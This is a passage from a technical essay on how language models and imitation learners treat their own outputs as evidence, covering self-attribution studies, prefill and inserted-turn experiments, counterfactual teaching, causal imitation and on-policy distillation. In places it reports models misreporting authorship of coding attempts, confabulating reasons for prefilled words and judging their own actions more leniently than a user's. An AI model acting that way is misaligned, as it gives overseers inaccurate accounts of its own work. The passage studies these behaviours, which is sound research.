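| Qwen3-4B, tuned | 17 points | 52% | 14% |
| Qwen3-4B, later tuned version (2507) | 17 points | 12% | 96% |

If tuning taught models to discount their own answers, the average change in the second column should shrink towards zero, since a "Yes" that makes the next answer more likely to be "No" is still an influence. The change fell in Mistral, stayed the same in Qwen2.5 and more than doubled in both tuned versions of Qwen3-4B.

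The system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, also strongly affected the later version of Qwen3-4B. When Armstrong instructed it to answer as a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent, the share of pairs with positive coupling rose from 12 to 81 percent. The heads that had pushed the second answer in one direction reversed their effect. Five other models used largely the same heads under both prompts.

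### The cost of removing the influence

Removing g everywhere damaged some models badly. Gemma-2-27B's perplexity rose to 15 times its normal level, and its accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell by 23 percentage points. Most of the damage came from editing the first token of the input, which many attention heads attend to by default and which helps keep the model's calculations stable. Leaving that token unedited greatly reduced the damage, and at most 14 percent of the coupling remained in the instruction-tuned models.

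| Model | Rise in perplexity, g removed everywhere | Rise in perplexity, first token left alone | Answers to single questions that stayed the same, first token left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1,440% | 10% | 94% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86% | 0.3% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81% | 0.2% | 95% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44% | 1.3% | 66% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 15% | 0.3% | 91% |
| 14 other tuned models | up to 8% | up to 1% | 78–99% |

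The last column shows that removing g changed a third or more of the answers in two Qwen3 models, even though these questions came without any earlier answer. This should not have happened if g recorded only past commitments. Armstrong concludes that g also carries part of a model's general tendency to say yes or no.

The edit also differs from treating the answer as an intervention, because it suppresses nearly all of the answer's influence, including its use as context that keeps a conversation coherent. Armstrong did not test the edited models on tasks that require consistency across turns.

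### What the survey leaves open

The experiment has no condition in which someone else gives the first answer, so its results, like those for the drafts in contextual drag, can't show whether authorship matters. A "Yes" from the user or another respondent might leave the same trace and shift the next answer just as much. If so, the commitment direction would record the last answer in the text, whoever gave it.

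Opinion questions also make self-delusion hard to identify. An adult who thinks most politicians are honest will probably also think they are trustworthy, so a model playing that adult is right to make the two answers agree. Its first answer settles part of the character's views, and there is no hidden fact for that answer to get wrong. We would therefore expect the answers to be linked if the model is continuing the text.

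Armstrong also inserted the first answers, so the models never acted on a choice of their own. Armstrong turned off thinking in the Qwen3 models, so the results may not carry over to a model that reasons before it answers and can reconsider what it said.

### Whose message it is

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, did vary the speaker. They took 150 short, neutral descriptions and placed each one in the assistant's turn, the user's turn or the system prompt. The wording was identical, so any difference in how a model processed it had to come from the label and formatting of the turn. They then measured the distances between the model's internal representations of the three versions:

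R = D(user, system) / {½ × [D(assistant, user) + D(assistant, system)]}

A small R means that the user and system versions resemble each other more than either resembles the assistant's version. By a criterion based on this ratio, the assistant's version was distinct in 13 of 25 open-weight models. In the other 12, it differed from the user and system versions no more than they differed from each other.

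The researchers also asked each model who had written the message. Only seven answered "you" noticeably more often for the assistant's message than for the others, and all seven were among the 13 with an internal mark. Without written reasoning, the clearest case was Qwen3.8-27B, which gave "you" a probability of 77 percent for the assistant's message and at most 7 percent for the others.

Li and colleagues then edited the mark in six of these models. When they gave the assistant's message the mark of a user's message, the models almost stopped identifying it as their own. The reverse edit made them identify a user's message as their own more often, though only slightly in some models. The edits also affected a guessing game in which one player keeps a number secret. In one message, the writer said they had the secret number, and the model had to act accordingly. Changing the mark changed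 which role some models took, although nobody asked them who had written anything.

So some models keep track of whose turn a message came from and use this to decide what to do. This skill doesn't simply come with general ability, since it was unrelated to published scores on graduate-level science questions. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B share Qwen3.8-27B's architecture but lack the mark, which suggests the mark depends on training.

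The mark can also depend on small formatting details. Qwen3.8-27B's chat format adds an empty reasoning block to the assistant's earlier messages. With reasoning turned off, the model claimed its own messages 79 percent of the time when the block was present and 10 percent when the researchers left it out.

None of the tasks tested whether a model relies less on a statement when it appears in the model's own turn. A model could use the mark to identify its role in a game and still treat its own guess about an author as fact.

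### More certainty after familiar text

The messages in that study were not the models' own writing. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) compared text that models had written themselves with text by other models. Five instruction-tuned models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all the answers. The researchers measured the entropy of the next-token predictions, which is zero when a model is certain of the next token and 0.69 when it gives two tokens half the probability each.

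Every model's predictions had the lowest entropy on its own answers. The predictions of the base version of Llama-3.1-70B did not have their lowest entropy on the tuned version's text. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion, where the gap was between 0.1 and 0.4.

Released copies of OLMo-3 32B from several stages of training show when the effect appears. The base model showed almost no effect. After training on example answers, the model was more certain about its own text only when that text stood in the assistant's turn. Training on preferences between answers extended the effect to text outside that turn, and reinforcement learning widened it.

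These results fit the theory that a base model treats its own text like anyone else's, and they show that post-training can change this. But a model that is more certain about the next word isn't necessarily more confident in a fact. A tuned model often settles on a topic before it writes anything. When asked to think of a food, for example, it names the same one far more consistently than a base model does. It may be more certain when continuing its own text because it was already likely to write something similar.

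In any case, entropy can't show whether a model discounts its own words. In the example of the two authors, the model gives Edinburgh a probability of 70 percent if it counts "Maxwell" as evidence and 30 percent if it discounts the name. The entropy of that yes-or-no prediction is 0.61 either way.

### Words that the model didn't mean to say

Developers and users can sometimes prefill a model's reply, which means writing the beginning and having the model continue. Lindsey (2026) used prefilling in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* to test how Anthropic's Claude models judge whether a word was their own. The model read a sentence and was asked for the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey prefilled an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually answered that it was an accident.

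The model could reach this verdict from the sentence alone, since "bread" doesn't fit it. To find out whether the model also used its earlier internal state, Lindsey repeated the test while adding the activity pattern for "bread" to the model's processing of the sentence, before the word appeared. Claude Opus 4.1 then accepted the word as intentional much more often, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern for a different word didn't have this effect, and neither did adding the "bread" pattern after the reply. The model therefore seems to compare the word with what it was about to write. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Lindsey stresses that such abilities are still unreliable.

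G. and Lindsey found a similar check in Llama-3.1-70B. They asked it to think of a food but began its answer with "Haggis is". The model usually reported that someone had prefilled the answer. They then replaced its stored representation of the question with one from "Describe haggis", a prompt that the opening fits naturally. Across five topics, the probability that the model reported a prefill was between 56 and 99 percent before the replacement. Afterward it was less than 1 percent for four topics and 16 percent for the fifth.

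The replacement worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict. So the model compares its answer with the question when someone asks about a prefill, but may not do so while writing. The surprise signal that affects its certainty about the next word did not affect the verdict.

### Recognizing and discounting

Wang and colleagues found that some frontier models can recognize inserted turns, and also measured whether the models then resisted them. They used harmless choices, such as between independent and blockbuster games, and kept only those on which a model gave the same answer to seven versions of the question. They then inserted text in favour of the other option and recorded whether the model returned to its usual choice. In a later turn, they asked the model whether any of the text had come from someone else.

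Across models and set-ups, the two measures had a correlation of only 0.08. Claude Opus 4.5 often showed one response without the other.

| Where the inserted text stood | Reported the insertion but followed it | Returned to its usual choice but didn't report the insertion |
|---|---|---|
| In the reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| At the start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| In an earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

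The middle column doesn't prove that the model had detected the insertion while following it, because the question came afterwards and the model may have made the comparison only then, as Llama did. When Wang and colleagues asked models to continue altered conversations, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever mentioned the alteration without being asked about it.

The last column doesn't prove discounting either. The models had firm preferences on these questions, so they could return to those preferences without noticing anything odd about the text. Consistent with this, inserted text in an unfamiliar style mainly made the Claude models more likely to report an insertion, while inserted text that disagreed with a model's preference mainly made it more likely to change course. In the disputed-paper example, the model has no firm view to return to.

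Models can also rely on poor evidence when they say whether they wrote something. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a coding attempt as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes relied on hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by mistake.

Even a model that recognized inserted text perfectly would meet only part of what the theory requires. In these experiments, a model does well if it rejects words that came from someone else. To avoid self-delusion, it has to rely less on its own uninformed guess than on the same words from a person who knows the answer. Models may well have the opposite bias, since Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues found in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) that models can judge their own actions more leniently than identical actions presented by a user.

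A test of whether a model discounts its own words would need a fact that the model can only guess. For example, researchers could have the model guess a paper's author, say "Maxwell", and then predict where the author works. They would compare that prediction with the one it makes when a well-informed user supplies the same name. Asking the model whether it meant to write "Maxwell" would not test discounting, because the correct answer could be yes even though the name was a guess.

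## Training a model to treat its actions as interventions

A model trained on informed people's text learns to treat each statement as informed, including its own guesses. Ortega and colleagues propose a way to prevent this by changing what the model learns from, when an expert can take part in the training. Their scheme needs a task with a hidden variable, θ, that changes from run to run and that only the expert sees. In the five-armed bandit, θ is the number of the best arm.

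### Factual and counterfactual teaching

A training run goes as follows:

1. The software draws a value of θ and shows it to the expert but not to the model.
2. The model predicts the expert's next action, giving a probability to each option.
3. The software draws the model's own action from those probabilities. This action takes effect and becomes part of the history.
4. The expert states what they would have done in the same situation. The model receives the usual logarithmic penalty for the probability it gave to that action. The software then discards the expert's answer, so it never enters the history.
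5. The model predicts the result of its own action, sees the actual result, and receives the same kind of penalty for its prediction.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the run ends, and the next run starts with a new θ.

Ortega and colleagues call step 4 counterfactual teaching, because the model learns from an action that the expert would have taken but didn't. Step 5 is factual teaching, because the model learns from what happened. The software must also treat the draw in step 3 as fixed when it adjusts the parameters. Otherwise training could change the model's actions just to make later predictions easier.

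After training, the developers freeze the parameters. The model can still adapt within a run, because it reads the history.

### Why this gives the right probabilities

The right probabilities result from who chose the actions in the training data, and none of these steps applies the do-operator. For example, 1,000 first pulls of arm 3 in the bandit could be made either by the expert or by a model that can't see which arm is best.

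| Out of 1,000 first pulls of arm 3 | Expert pulled it | Model pulled it |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 3 is the best arm | 600 | 200 |
| Arm 3 is the best arm, but the pull fails | 150 | 50 |
| Another arm is the best, and the pull fails | 300 | 600 |
| Share of failures in which arm 3 is the best | 33% | 8% |
| How often the expert would pull arm 3 next | 27% | 14% |

The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each target occurs. A model trained on the expert's games therefore learns 27 percent, as conditioning gives, while one trained with counterfactual teaching learns 14 percent, as intervention gives.

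The general proof follows the same reasoning. For a given θ, the probability of reaching a particular history during training is

P(θ) × Π P_model(aᵢ | earlier history) × Π P(oᵢ | θ, earlier history, aᵢ)

where Π multiplies the terms for all the steps so far. The model chose its actions without seeing θ, so the first product is the same for every θ and cancels when we compare them. What remains is P(θ | do(a₁, …, aₜ), o₁, …, oₜ), in which only the observations count as evidence. The best prediction of the expert's next action averages over θ with these weights, which is the corrected rule for acting. The proof assumes that the network is flexible enough to represent this rule and that training finds it.

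A language model needs both kinds of teaching for every word, because either the user or the model could write it. Ortega and colleagues suggest treating a word and its intervened version as two different symbols. With a vocabulary of two words, there are 8 possible texts of three words, but 64 if we also distinguish who wrote each word.

The scheme corrects what the model infers from its own guess, but it doesn't make the guess more accurate. Suppose developers used it for the disputed paper, with an expert who always names the right author and withdraws any wrong name already in the text. The model would still write "Maxwell" one time in four, because Maxwell is the author that often. But since its guess would be independent of who wrote the paper, it would learn to withdraw "Maxwell" 75 percent of the times it had written it.

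### Why recordings are not enough

Developers usually have recordings of experts rather than an expert who can answer questions during training. Suppose the expert in a recorded game pulls arm 1 first, but the model samples arm 3. The recording doesn't show what would have happened after pulling arm 3, or what the expert would have done next.

The software could switch to another recording that begins with arm 3. But the expert in that game may have pulled arm 3 because it was the best, so the hidden variable may differ. Among recordings that begin with a failed pull of arm 3, arm 3 is the best arm in 33 percent, but the correct probability is 8 percent. More recordings would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. Ortega and colleagues point out that the error remains even if the recordings include every possible sequence of actions and results.

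Counterfactual teaching corrects delusion, which better prediction alone can't remove. It collects data much as DAgger does, although DAgger was designed for exposure bias. Without an expert's answers, developers need an assumption about the hidden variable that can take their place. In 2021 Ortega and colleagues called the choice of such assumptions an open problem.

### Policies that repeat their last action

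Engineers saw the symptom in self-driving cars before they had a causal explanation for it. When they gave a driving model its recent history, it often repeated its last steering, braking or acceleration command. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, call this latching and explain it the same way as self-delusion. They also note that counterfactual teaching and FORWARD, an algorithm Ross and Bagnell published in 2010, are equivalent if both use the logarithmic penalty.

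Swamy and colleagues used a five-armed bandit to compare a learner that treated its own pulls as the expert's with one that treated them as interventions. They varied how often the expert made mistakes and how often the feedback was wrong. After 2,000 pulls, the second learner matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. The first either matched the expert or failed badly, and a small change in the settings could switch it from one outcome to the other. In one failing case, it kept pulling the arm it had picked first, so it was right in only one run out of five.

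The boundary depends on how much a pull raises an arm's odds compared with how much a failure lowers them. If the pull has the larger effect, a learner that settles on a wrong arm can keep pulling it forever.

In the bandit of Ortega and colleagues, the factor is 6 for a pull and 3 for feedback, so the learner can get stuck. If the expert picked the best arm 40 percent of the time and the feedback stayed the same, the factor for a pull would be 2.7, and the learner would recover. At 45 percent, the factor for a pull would be 3.3, and the learner could get stuck.

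Swamy and colleagues also prove that on-policy learners can match the expert's average performance in the long run if the hidden variable stays fixed during an episode, the history eventually reveals it, and the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. On-policy learners need either an expert to question or an environment to practise in. For learners trained only on recordings, the guarantee depends on the sum of all their errors, including early ones. In some problems these learners never match the expert, even if their error on the expert's recordings shrinks to zero.

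In a simulation of a running robot called HalfCheetah, the expert knew the target speed. The learner could see only whether it was too fast or too slow, so it needed its history to estimate the target. But a learner trained on recordings performed worse when Swamy and colleagues let it see its last five steps. A DAgger learner did not show the same sharp decline, and it eventually predicted the expert's actions better with the history than without it.

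A text about a paper meets the first of these assumptions because the same author writes all of it, but it often doesn't meet the second because the model receives no observations while it writes.

### Inferring the hidden variable from the environment

Vuorio and colleagues replace the expert's answers with practice in the environment. The imitator first explores, and a second network learns to summarize each run in a way that helps predict what the environment does next. Because the imitator's actions don't depend on θ, any information about θ in the summary must come from the environment's responses. The network then estimates θ for each of the expert's recordings, and the imitator learns what the expert does for each estimate. When deployed, the imitator updates its estimate of θ after every response and acts on it.

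This requires access to the environment and a hidden variable that stays fixed throughout each run. Vuorio and colleagues prove that recordings alone can be enough, but only if there are infinitely many, each is infinitely long, and every action recurs forever in every situation. The bandit's expert sometimes pulls each arm, so a very long recording would show how often each one pays out. The assumption that every action recurs fails in the prize-or-frog problem, because the expert never opens the wrong box.

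The researchers tested the practical method on the bandit and three simulated control tasks. In one control task, a spacecraft had to land even though its left and right engine controls might be swapped, and only the expert knew whether they were. The method did better than ordinary imitation in all three control tasks, matched DAgger in two and came close in the third. The researchers had made these environments somewhat random so that the expert's actions would be more informative than the environment's responses. The results therefore show that the method works where delusion is strong, but they don't show how common such tasks are.

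Because the method needs responses from outside, it would suit conversations better than documents with a single author.

### Confounders that the expert sees only in part

*Causal imitation* has since become a small field of its own. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that it is needed because standard guarantees for imitation assume that the expert and the imitator observe the same things. Recent methods drop that assumption but make others.

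*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) considers an airline whose pricing experts know about holidays and events that the records leave out. The recorded prices also reflect fluctuating operating costs, which the experts didn't know when they chose their profit margins. A model that imitates the prices would copy these fluctuations as if they were part of the experts' strategy.

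Their remedy is to use the older part of the history as an instrument, which here means data that can't be related to the current noise. They look for a policy π that satisfies

E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

where aₜ is the recorded action, hₜ the history so far, and hₜ₋ₖ the history up to k steps earlier. Given the older history, the policy's errors must average zero. This works if the noise is simply added to the expert's action and becomes independent after k steps. The developers must know k or an upper limit for it, which they generally can't verify from the data.

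The method did better than the other imitation methods in a ticket-pricing simulation and three robot simulations. Its advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer, and at k = 20 in the ticket simulation its performance was close to that of a method that ignored the experts' private knowledge.

However, the method does not fully remove self-delusion. It aims to learn the expert's average action given the recorded history, which includes the expert's past actions. If the imitator later reads its own actions in their place, it will still treat them as evidence of what the expert knew. Shao and colleagues solve the problem of shared noise, but their method can avoid delusion only if the rest of the history reveals the hidden information. They also cite a 2024 result by Ruan and colleagues that exact imitation under hidden confounding is impossible without further assumptions.

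*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) assumes that the developers know the causal diagram, meaning which variables influence which others. In one of its tasks, a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the imitator has only a compass that the wind disturbs. An imitator that learns to turn when the compass points east will hit the walls when the wind changes. The diagram shows that the imitator should ignore the compass and use the robot's position, joint angles and speed.

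To keep the calculation manageable over long tasks, they also assume that influences last only a limited time and that the diagram is the same at every step. But choosing the right variables was not enough. The table shows the success of two earlier causal methods as a percentage of the expert's. One copies the expert's actions, and the other practises in the environment while a critic compares its behaviour with the expert's.

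| Maze | Approximate steps in a successful run | Copying the expert | Practising with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, four-legged robot | 300 | 88.9% | 84.6% |
| Large maze, four-legged robot | 700 | 71.2% | 13.1% |
| Medium maze, humanoid robot | More than 1,000 | 30.8% | 0% |

The robot imitating the expert followed the expert's route at first, then drifted off it and couldn't get back. This drift is exposure bias, and it remained after the confounding had been dealt with. The new methods, which also learn from the robot's own attempts, reached about 90 percent of the expert's success rate on average. Methods that ignored the causal diagram almost always failed.

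The misleading compass is an observation, not one of the robot's own actions, so this task is closer to causal confusion than to self-delusion. The task still shows that correcting for hidden causes may not reduce compounding errors.

### Learning from the results of one's own actions

Douglas and colleagues show that a model can lose the delusion without an expert if it trains on its own actions and their real results. In the model's own games, the action a is independent of θ, so P(θ | a) is just P(θ). The ordinary prediction of the result, o, then becomes

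P(o | a) = Σ P(o | θ, a) × P(θ | a) = Σ P(o | θ, a) × P(θ)

which is the same as P(o | do(a)). Nobody has to reveal θ, but each game needs a fresh value that doesn't depend on the model's choice, and the training data must include what really happened. If developers retrained a model on its own text without adding any results, its unfounded claims would remain uncorrected.

In the earlier scheme, this is factual teaching without counterfactual teaching. The model learns what results to expect from its actions, but not what an informed person would have done.

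The researchers tested the idea with a padlock that has 15 switches. The switches start in random positions, the player flips one per turn, and the lock opens when all of them match a secret code. Ten positions in the code are the same in every game, and the other five are set at random each time. The training games came from experts who knew the whole code and never needed a second try. A small transformer trained on these games could learn the ten fixed positions but had to guess the other five.

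In the experts' games, the lock opens once they have flipped the last switch they need. The model learned to expect the lock to open after its own guesses too. To measure this delusion, the researchers calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities that the lock would open and the correct ones. The divergence was 1.386 at first, the same as for a model that is certain of success when the true chance is one in four (ln 4 ≈ 1.386).

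The researchers then had the model play its own games, labelled each game with its real outcome, and trained the model further on them. The delusion score fell to 0.177, but the share of locks the model opened barely changed, from 16.3 to 17.1 percent. These percentages would fit 1,667 and 1,746 successes in 10,240 games, and if those are the counts, the difference could easily be due to chance. A model trained from scratch on random play opened only 0.05 percent of locks, so the first model had learned a great deal from the experts' games despite the delusion.

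The small change in accuracy suggests that the model learned to expect failure but not to keep trying. A player who sets the ten known switches and then flips each of the other five once tries 6 of the 32 possible combinations, and so succeeds 19 percent of the time. A player who kept trying new combinations could open every lock within 31 flips of setting the known switches. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training corrected the model's expectations than that it improved the model's behaviour.

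### Expecting someone else to make the later moves

Further training on the model's own games also addresses predictor-policy incoherence, the failure to anticipate its own later moves. In the three-card game described earlier, a player who opens with a diamond needs two more to win, and one who opens with a heart wins half the time. A model trained on random players and conditioned on winning opens with a diamond, the best first card, with probability 1/3:

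P(diamond | win) = (½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½ × ½) = ⅓

The ¼ is the chance that a random player who opens with a diamond picks the other two correctly. The conditioned model would always pick them correctly, so the right value for its own play is 1. If the model trains on its own games and the developers condition it on winning again, the calculation uses 1 instead of ¼, and the odds of opening with a diamond double in each further round.

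| Player | Opens with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players in the training data | 50% | 37.5% |
| Model conditioned on winning | 33% | 67% |
| After one round of retraining | 50% | 75% |
| After two rounds | 67% | 83% |
| After three rounds | 80% | 90% |
| After four rounds | 89% | 94% |

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining of this kind converges on an optimal policy. At the last move of a game, each round of retraining multiplies the odds of choosing one move over another by the ratio of their chances of success. If two moves start out equally likely and succeed 90 and 80 percent of the time, the model chooses the better one 99 percent of the time after about 39 rounds. Once the last moves are close to optimal, the same reasoning applies to the moves before them.

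The theorem assumes a finite number of situations, actions and steps, and a final reward of 0 or 1. The starting policy must give every action a nonzero probability in every situation, because retraining can't make a model choose an action it never tries. The theorem also assumes that the player can see the whole situation and that the model learns the resulting probabilities exactly.

*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) also proves that the average reward never falls from one round to the next. In the card game, for example, the win rate rises even in the first step, when the model becomes less likely to open with the best card. The paper also shows that, if chance plays no part in how the game moves from one situation to another, k rounds of conditioning give the same policy as asking the original model for moves that would succeed k times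 in a row. Developers can therefore choose between training the model further and sampling many attempts from the original model each time they use it.

Karwowski and Douglas use a mountain race to distinguish coherence from optimality. A runner can take a forest trail, which succeeds three times in four, or a ridge, which always succeeds if the runner later makes the correct turn. A model that expects to turn at random gives the ridge a ½ chance of success and, choosing each route in proportion to its chance of success, takes the ridge 40 percent of the time. A model that knows it will make the correct turn gives the ridge a chance of 1, but may still choose in proportion and take it only 57 percent of the time. That policy is coherent because the model correctly predicts its own later behaviour, but it is not optimal, since an optimal runner would always take the ridge.

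### Tic-tac-toe

To test retraining on a real network, Douglas and colleagues trained a transformer with 2.7 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. They conditioned it on winning, had it play 10,000 games against an opponent that moved at random, and trained it further on those games. They did this twice. A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. The incoherence score measures how much the model's moves change when it is conditioned on winning.

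| Model conditioned on winning | Score when going first | Score when going second | Incoherence when going first | Incoherence when going second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.713 | 0.615 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one round | 0.823 | 0.678 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.833 | 0.683 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. The model always went first in the retraining games, but it also improved when going second. Incoherence fell after one round and then rose again, ending above its starting value for the player going first. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that incoherence disappears in the limit, but it means the results are not good evidence that greater coherence caused the better scores.

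Karwowski and Douglas found a closer link in 140 small, randomly generated decision problems, using a revised measure of incoherence. Over four rounds of retraining, higher reward was associated with lower incoherence (average correlation 0.98). They calculated the policies exactly, so the result supports the theory but doesn't show that a trained network would behave the same way.

### From toy games to language models

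Both networks in these experiments had only a few million parameters, and each learned a single game. The formal treatment of delusion covers a hidden state that matters for one step, with only a brief extension to longer histories. A writer's knowledge, by contrast, affects a whole text in many ways. Douglas and colleagues suggest full-scale language models as a next step, and Karwowski and Douglas say experiments with sequence models are still needed.

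The games also make the necessary feedback easy to get, because the model sees at once whether the padlock has opened. When a language model names a paper's author, it gets no such feedback unless someone checks the claim. The padlock's code changes in every game, so the model can't memorize it. If developers repeatedly trained a language model on the same question about the paper, it could learn that Lindqvist was the author. To learn to discount its guesses, it would need many questions whose answers it couldn't know, with feedback on what it wrote after each guess.

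## Training language models on their own mistakes

During teacher forcing, a model never has to continue its own text. When developers train a model on answers it generated, the prefixes contain the mistakes it makes in use, and something outside the model scores what it writes after them. The score can be a reward, such as one point for a correct final answer, or it can come from a stronger teacher model that gives its own next-token probabilities at every position.

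Suppose a model has guessed at random that Maxwell, one of two candidate authors, wrote a paper, and now has to say where the author works. "Edinburgh" is right only 30 percent of the time after such a guess, so rewarding the model for naming the right city would teach it to avoid that answer. A teacher that knows no more about the paper, but assumes an informed writer wrote "Maxwell", would give Edinburgh a probability of 70 percent, and the model would learn to copy that probability. Both kinds of training reduce exposure bias, but self-delusion goes away only if the feedback depends on the facts.

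### On-policy distillation

In the older form of distillation, the small student model learns from a fixed set of texts. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, had the student write the texts instead:

1. The software picks a prompt. With probability λ the student writes an answer, and otherwise the software takes one from a fixed set.
2. The teacher reads the answer and gives its next-token probabilities at every position.
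3. Training adjusts the student to bring its own probabilities closer to the teacher's, averaged over all positions.
4. The steps repeat with the updated student, so the texts change as it improves.

With λ = 1, training is fully on-policy and close to DAgger, with the teacher model as the expert that can continue any text the student generates. Like DAgger, it avoids the fault in scheduled sampling.

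The students had 77 to 800 million parameters, and the teacher had about 3 billion. The students had all been through supervised training first, because a teacher's feedback is of little use on incoherent text. On average, on-policy training improved them 2.1 times as much as the older methods did on summarizing, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic problems.

The result also depends on how one measures the gap between student and teacher. The divergence D, used earlier to define exposure bias, averages over the words that the teacher would write. Its reverse averages over the words that the student would write:

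D_reverse(prefix) = Σ Q(w | prefix) × ln [Q(w | prefix) / P(w | prefix)]

where P is the teacher's probability and Q the student's. Suppose the teacher gives a wrong word 0.1 percent, the student gives it 10 percent, and both put the rest on the right word. D is then 0.10 and its reverse 0.37. The reverse measure penalizes the student more for words that the teacher would avoid, at the price of less varied text. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best choice depends on the task.

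Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* turns the reverse measure into a reward for each token, ln P − ln Q. A token to which the student gave 50 percent and the teacher 1 percent scores −3.9. These scores show where the student went wrong, whereas a reward for the final answer is one number for the whole text. The lab cites the Qwen3 developers' results on the 2024 AIME. A student trained on fixed answers scored 55.0 percent. Reinforcement learning raised that to 67.6 percent using 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 percent using 1,800.

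Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers have since reported using this method or something similar. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that the method works only if the teacher and student reason in compatible ways and the teacher can do something the student has not already seen in training.

An example from Thinking Machines Lab shows a limit of learning from a teacher's scores. The correct answer to a question about how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan is none, because they melt, but the student treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher, which solves the problem correctly, gave low scores to the words that began the wrong approach, but it did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the preceding text. The student therefore learns not to begin a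 wrong approach, but it learns to abandon one it has already begun only if the teacher would have done so at that point.

### When it beats plain imitation

Developers keep finding that on-policy distillation does better than plain imitation, although in theory on-policy training should not be needed so often. Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that if the student can represent the expert's behaviour exactly, plain imitation with the logarithmic penalty is already optimal in the worst case, and the number of recordings it needs doesn't grow with the length of the task. This doesn't conflict with the quadratic bound on compounding error, which assumes a given error rate per step.

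*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers the explanation that real experts make mistakes. In the paper's model, the expert takes the right action with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution. The student has to match how the expert would act without the noise.

A recording of H steps is free of noise with probability (1 − η)ᴴ. At 1 percent noise and 1,000 steps, that is one recording in 23,000. The others go on from situations that a perfect expert would not have reached, so they say little about the later part of the right path. For an expert with one right action in each situation, the number of recordings needed grows in proportion to

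ln(number of candidate policies) / [ε × (1 − η)ᴴ⁺²]

where ε is the error allowed. Sriraman and colleagues prove that every method that learns only from recordings faces exponential growth of this kind in the worst case.

On-policy training avoids it because the student acts and the expert only comments. A bad comment never enters the history, so it spoils one piece of advice and nothing after it. The number of rounds then grows in proportion to

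ln(number of candidate policies) / [ε × (1 − α(1 + ρ))²]

Here α is an upper limit on the noise rate, and ρ is the highest probability that the noise gives to any single action. The formula does not depend on the length H. It requires α(1 + ρ) to be less than 1, which ensures that the right action stays more likely than any particular wrong one. If the expert may vary its correct actions, the general guarantee holds only if the developers know the noise, and the number of rounds can grow with H².

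These results assume that the student can represent the clean expert's policy, and that expert and student see the same situation. The second assumption rules out facts that the expert knows and the student doesn't, so the theory explains why on-policy training helps with noisy teachers but doesn't cover self-delusion.

The researchers tested the idea on a small transformer that adds 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out each step. With a noise-free expert, plain imitation learned fastest. With 20 percent noise, plain imitation and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing in more than a million queries, while the researchers' version, NAIL, reached perfect accuracy. NAIL differs mainly in having the student always pick its most likely next token, which keeps stray errors out of its prefixes.

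The noise in this test was harsher than in the theory. Once a text contained an error, the expert produced only noise. This setup favours whichever method keeps its prefixes free of errors, and it means the expert could not have taught a model to recover from a mistake.

They also trained a Gemma 3 student with 270 million parameters on school mathematics, using a teacher with 1 billion parameters. On-policy methods beat plain imitation even when the teacher ran at its normal temperature. At temperature 4 the teacher got every problem wrong, and only the student trained with the reverse-measure version of NAIL learned anything from it.

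### Rewarding the second attempt

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration that a model can learn to revise its own answers from rewards rather than a teacher's feedback. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash attempted each mathematics problem and then, after a prompt that there might be an error, wrote a second solution without being told whether the first was right. Before training, accuracy fell from 52.6 percent on the first attempt to 41.4 percent on the second.

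Supervised training on examples of corrections did little to improve self-correction. A model trained on the original model's wrong answers paired with right ones got better at correcting the original model's answers but worse at correcting the ones it now wrote itself. Training had changed its mistakes, so the examples no longer matched them. The models also tended to repeat their first answer almost unchanged.

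Ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts led to the same habit, since a model can earn full reward on the training problems by getting them right first time and then repeating itself. The researchers' method, SCoRe, works against this in two stages. In the first, it rewards the second answer while keeping first answers close to the original model's, so that there are still mistakes to correct. In the second, it rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

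bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the size of the bonus. With α = 2, correcting a wrong answer earns 3 points on the second attempt, keeping a right one earns 1, and spoiling a right one costs 2.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong answers corrected (share of all problems) | Right answers spoiled (share of all problems) |
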